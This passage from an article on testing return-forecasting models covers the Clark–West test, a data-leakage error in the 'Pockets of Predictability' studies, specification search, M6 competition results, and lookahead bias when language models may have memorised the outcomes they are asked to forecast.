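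Clark and West (2006), in *Approximately Normal Tests for Equal Predictive Accuracy in Nested Models*, correct for this noise. Let $\hat y_{1t}$ be the mean forecast and $\hat y_{2t}$ the regression's. For each test period, they calculate

$$f_t = (y_t-\hat y_{1t})^2 - \left[(y_t-\hat y_{2t})^2 - (\hat y_{1t}-\hat y_{2t})^2\right].$$

The last term removes the squared distance between the two forecasts from the regression's error. The researcher then tests whether the average of $f_t$ is above zero, using a one-sided critical value of 1.645 at the 5% level or 1.282 at the 10% level. Multiplying out the squares gives

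$$\bar f = \frac{2}{P}\sum_t (y_t-\hat y_{1t})(\hat y_{2t}-\hat y_{1t}),$$

where $P$ is the number of forecasts. The statistic is therefore positive if the regression tends to forecast above the mean when the outcome turns out to be above it.

Clark and West checked both tests in 48 sets of simulations in which the extra predictors were useless. A correct test at the 10% level should reject in 10% of samples. In the typical set, the unadjusted test rejected in less than 1% and the adjusted one in about 8%.

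The adjustment changes what is being tested as well as the critical values. In the earlier regression with ten predictors, 240 months of data and a true R² of 1%, the out-of-sample R² was about −3%. The variance of the forecasts was about 5.1% of the variance of returns, so the adjustment adds back 5.1% and the average of $f_t$ becomes about +2%. With enough test data, the Clark–West test would correctly detect that the predictors contain information, but an investor would still get worse forecasts from the regression than from the mean.

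A significant Clark–West statistic is therefore consistent with a negative R². In a forum thread titled *Clark-McCracken test*, Todd Clark advises forecasters to use the smaller model if it is the true one, because it should forecast better in a finite sample. In another thread, *DMARIANO*, he explains that the ordinary Diebold–Mariano test is conservative for nested models at short horizons. If the test still favours the larger model, that is good evidence that the larger model's forecasts are more accurate.

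Clark and West derive their results for linear models fitted by least squares, and they warn that some of the theory may not apply to nonlinear ones. Their adjustment is unnecessary when neither forecast is a special case of the other, as in a comparison of the training mean with persistence.

### Leakage and the pockets of predictability

No significance test can correct for leakage, where a model uses data that was not available at the time of the forecast. Leakage can be hard to spot, as a dispute over US stock returns shows. Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2023), in *Pockets of Predictability*, reported that market returns are predictable only in short periods, or pockets, separated by long unpredictable stretches. An investor who could recognise a pocket at the time would naturally use a model inside it and the historical average outside it.

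Their method forecasts daily returns from variables such as the dividend–price ratio, using a regression that gives more weight to recent data. It then compares the squared errors of these forecasts with those of the historical average. A day counts as part of a pocket if, based on these comparisons, the regression is expected to have the smaller error.

Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025), in a replication also titled *Pockets of Predictability*, found that the original paper's code did not match its published description. The code used data from both before and after each day to classify that day as inside or outside a pocket. They report that correcting the error invalidates most of the original conclusions.

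A simple case shows why the error matters so much. Suppose that the model and the mean are equally accurate, and that the daily differences in their squared errors are independent with standard deviation $s$. A researcher selects the days on which the model did better on average over the surrounding 250 days. The model's average advantage on the selected days is then

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{250}}\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \approx 0.05\,s.$$

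Over 5,000 selected days, a standard calculation would give a t-statistic of about 3.6 for a model with no advantage. If the researcher selects each day using only the 250 days before it, the expected advantage is zero.

Farmer, Schmidt and Timmermann (2024) acknowledge their mistake in *Comment on Cakici, Fieberg, Neumaier, Poddig, and Zaremba*. They explain that they had compiled an old version of a function under a name suggesting that it used only past data. The return forecasts did not use future data, so the error affected only the choice of pockets. With the code corrected, many more pockets appeared, some lasting a single day, and the evidence of predictability became much weaker or disappeared.

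They then proposed a new version that shrinks the forecasts towards zero, limits extreme forecasts and requires a pocket to last at least 21 trading days. They report that all the main conclusions hold again. Shrinkage is a sensible remedy for noisy return forecasts, but they chose this version after seeing the corrected one fail on the same data.

#### How much the details matter

Cakici, Fieberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil in the Details*, tested how far the new result depends on such choices. They varied nine of them, including the amount of shrinkage and the minimum length of a pocket, and ran all 19,440 combinations. Most were not significantly more accurate than the historical average at the 5% level on the Clark–West test, which a model can pass without having the smaller error.

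Some small changes had large effects. One strategy based on the 2024 version earned 4.51% a year beyond what its exposure to the market explained. Restoring a time trend that the 2023 method used to identify pockets cut this to 1.65%. Shrinking the forecasts towards the historical average instead of zero cut it to 1.05%.

The 19,440 versions use the same returns and many are nearly identical, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence. Some may also combine choices that no careful researcher would make. The weak average result therefore doesn't prove that the best-justified version fails. But the 2024 version did better than almost all of the alternatives, as one would expect if part of its success came from fitting its details to the data.

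The gains also faded, and from 1990 to 2016 the typical version earned almost nothing beyond its market exposure. The 2024 strategies did not have a higher Sharpe ratio than buy-and-hold in those years, even with trading costs of only 0.05% per trade. *Daily Returns Predictability*, a thesis that extends the data to 2024, likewise finds that the leak inflated the original gains.

#### Searching and leaking are different problems

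Repeated search can produce impressive results without any leak. A researcher who tests 20 useless and unrelated models at the 5% level has a 64% chance of finding at least one significant result. *Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) tested several research procedures on pure noise. In 99.3% of simulations, a procedure that searched for the best-looking strategy found a significant result in the data it had searched. The rate was 100% for a procedure that used future data and 6.0% for one that made random choices.

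Testing on later data usually exposes a lucky pattern found by search, because the pattern does not continue. It cannot expose a leak of future information if the leak continues into the test period. A researcher can reduce the effects of search by keeping a final test set unused during the search, but finding a leak requires checking when each number became available.

Leaks often come from routine data cleaning. *The Corporate Bond Factor Replication Crisis* (2026) examines studies that remove or limit extreme bond returns with thresholds computed from the full sample. Investors at the time could not have known those thresholds, so they could not have followed the strategy that produced the reported returns.

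### The M6 competition

Forecasts submitted before the outcome rule out these leaks. The M6 competition collected such forecasts for 50 US stocks and 50 exchange-traded funds (funds that trade like shares) over 12 consecutive four-week rounds from March 2022. *The M6 forecasting competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

Before each round, teams gave the probability that each asset's return would rank in the lowest fifth of the 100 assets, the next fifth, and so on up to the highest. The organisers scored these with the ranked probability score. If $F_j$ is the forecast probability that the asset finishes in group $j$ or lower, and $Q_j$ is 1 if it does and 0 otherwise, the score is

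$$\text{RPS} = \frac15\sum_{j=1}^{5}(Q_j-F_j)^2.$$

Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect. The benchmark gave every asset a 20% chance of finishing in each group. This forecast scores $(0.8^2+0.6^2+0.4^2+0.2^2)/5 = 0.24$ for an asset that finishes in the lowest group and 0.08 for one in the middle group, and its average over all five groups is 0.16. A team that gave every asset a 100% chance of finishing in the top group would average 0.40.

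The benchmark resembles a training-mean forecast, since its probabilities are the overall frequencies of each result and use no current information. Of the 163 teams that entered from the start, 38 (23.3%) beat it over the whole competition, and only three beat it in all 12 rounds. The median team scored 0.162. Of the 163 teams, 25 submitted the benchmark's own probabilities, and about 28% of the other 138 beat it over the whole competition.

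Eleven teams beat both the forecasting benchmark and a separate investment benchmark, but none of them improved on the forecasting benchmark's score by more than 2.2%.

A team could make a gain of that size without predicting which assets would do well. Volatile shares finish in the highest and lowest groups more often than stable funds do. In a simple example, half the assets are volatile, with probabilities of 30%, 15%, 10%, 15% and 30% for the five groups, and half are stable, with 10%, 25%, 30%, 25% and 10%. A forecaster who knew these probabilities would score 0.155 on average, 3% better than the benchmark. A forecast based on each asset's past volatility would be a useful second baseline, especially since volatility is much easier to predict than returns.

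Overconfidence was common even among the 38 teams that beat the benchmark. When they gave an outcome a probability above about 30%, it happened less often than they had forecast. Their forecasts varied too much, like those of the regressions that correlate with returns but have a negative R².

Accurate forecasts also did not lead to better investments. Among teams with original forecasts, the correlation between forecasting and investment scores was only 0.04. The investment benchmark was an equal holding of all 100 assets. Of the 148 teams whose portfolios differed from it, only 47 did better.

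M6 also has limits as evidence about forecasting methods. It covered less than a year, and many teams lost interest. Only 26 of the 163 teams submitted new forecasts in every round, and 39 never updated their first submission. Some of the poor scores therefore reflect old forecasts rather than bad models.

### Models that may remember the test period

Live tests matter more for pretrained models, because a back-test may cover events described in their training data. For example, a language model used to forecast a bank's share price for March 2023 may have been trained on reports of that month's bank failures.

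*Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes the problem with a simple equation. If the outcome is $\mu(X_t)+\epsilon_{t+1}$, where $\mu(X_t)$ is the predictable part, a contaminated forecast is

$$\hat\mu_t = \mu(X_t) + \gamma L_t\,\epsilon_{t+1}.$$

$L_t$ measures how well the model has memorized the outcome, and $\gamma$ measures how much this memorization affects its forecast. This forecast correlates with the surprise $\epsilon_{t+1}$, which a genuine forecast cannot do.

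Even slight memorisation of past returns is enough to distort a back-test. If nothing is predictable and $\gamma L_t$ is always 0.005, the model's forecast includes 0.5% of each surprise. Its R² relative to a forecast of the true mean is then $1-0.995^2$, or about 1%, which would look like a notable success for daily returns. If the forecast included 10% of each surprise, the R² would be 19%.

Researchers have several ways to look for such memory. *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability* (2026) compares two language models whose training data end at different dates, to see whether their forecasts diverge once the outcomes fall outside one model's training data. It also uses a portfolio built from a model's recall of past currency returns as a benchmark. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) describes another method, which hides asset names and dates from the model. This makes recall harder, though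 a distinctive price pattern such as the crash of March 2020 could still reveal the date.

Pretrained time-series models pose a similar problem, but it is harder to detect. *It's TIME* (2026) points out that researchers can't easily recognise a column of numbers in the training data, because it has no obvious meaning. Training on related series can also leak information. Google's returns for 2025, for example, reflect much of what moved Amazon's shares on the same days. Unusually low error doesn't prove contamination, because *TSFMAudit* (2026) notes that smooth or strongly seasonal series are easy to forecast even when they weren't in the training data. That explanation is less plausible for stock returns, which are hard to forecast.

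#### Later data and live data

One remedy is to test a model only on data from after its release. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026), a study of the carbon intensity of electricity in nine Nordic zones, includes such a test but distinguishes it from a live one, because the researchers made the forecasts after the outcomes were known and could still have adjusted their methods to the results. They therefore also keep a log of forecasts that a scheduled program issues while most of the 96 target hours are in the future.

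Two new platforms require many models to register their forecasts before the data exist. The first results from *TS-Arena* (2025) cover a year of energy series, while *Impermanent* (2026) tests forecasts of activity on the software site GitHub. Neither set of series is financial, so these tests cannot show whether pretrained models beat a constant forecast of returns.

Tests on live data also need a simple baseline. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) cites a 2025 study of data from cloud-computing systems in which a seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the previous cycle, beat every pretrained model at every horizon. That study was not a live test, but a live test that ranked only the pretrained models would also miss such a result.

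The main drawback of testing stock return forecasts live is the time it takes. The Diebold–Mariano test formula implies that a model with a true R² of 0.5% on one daily series would need about 25 years of live forecasts to have a good chance of significantly beating the mean. Forecasting many assets at once shortens the wait, but by less than it would if their returns didn't move together. HAR had an R² of about 0.8 against a constant when forecasting volatility one day ahead, so a few months could be enough to show that a volatility model beats the mean. Showing that it beats HAR would take much longer.
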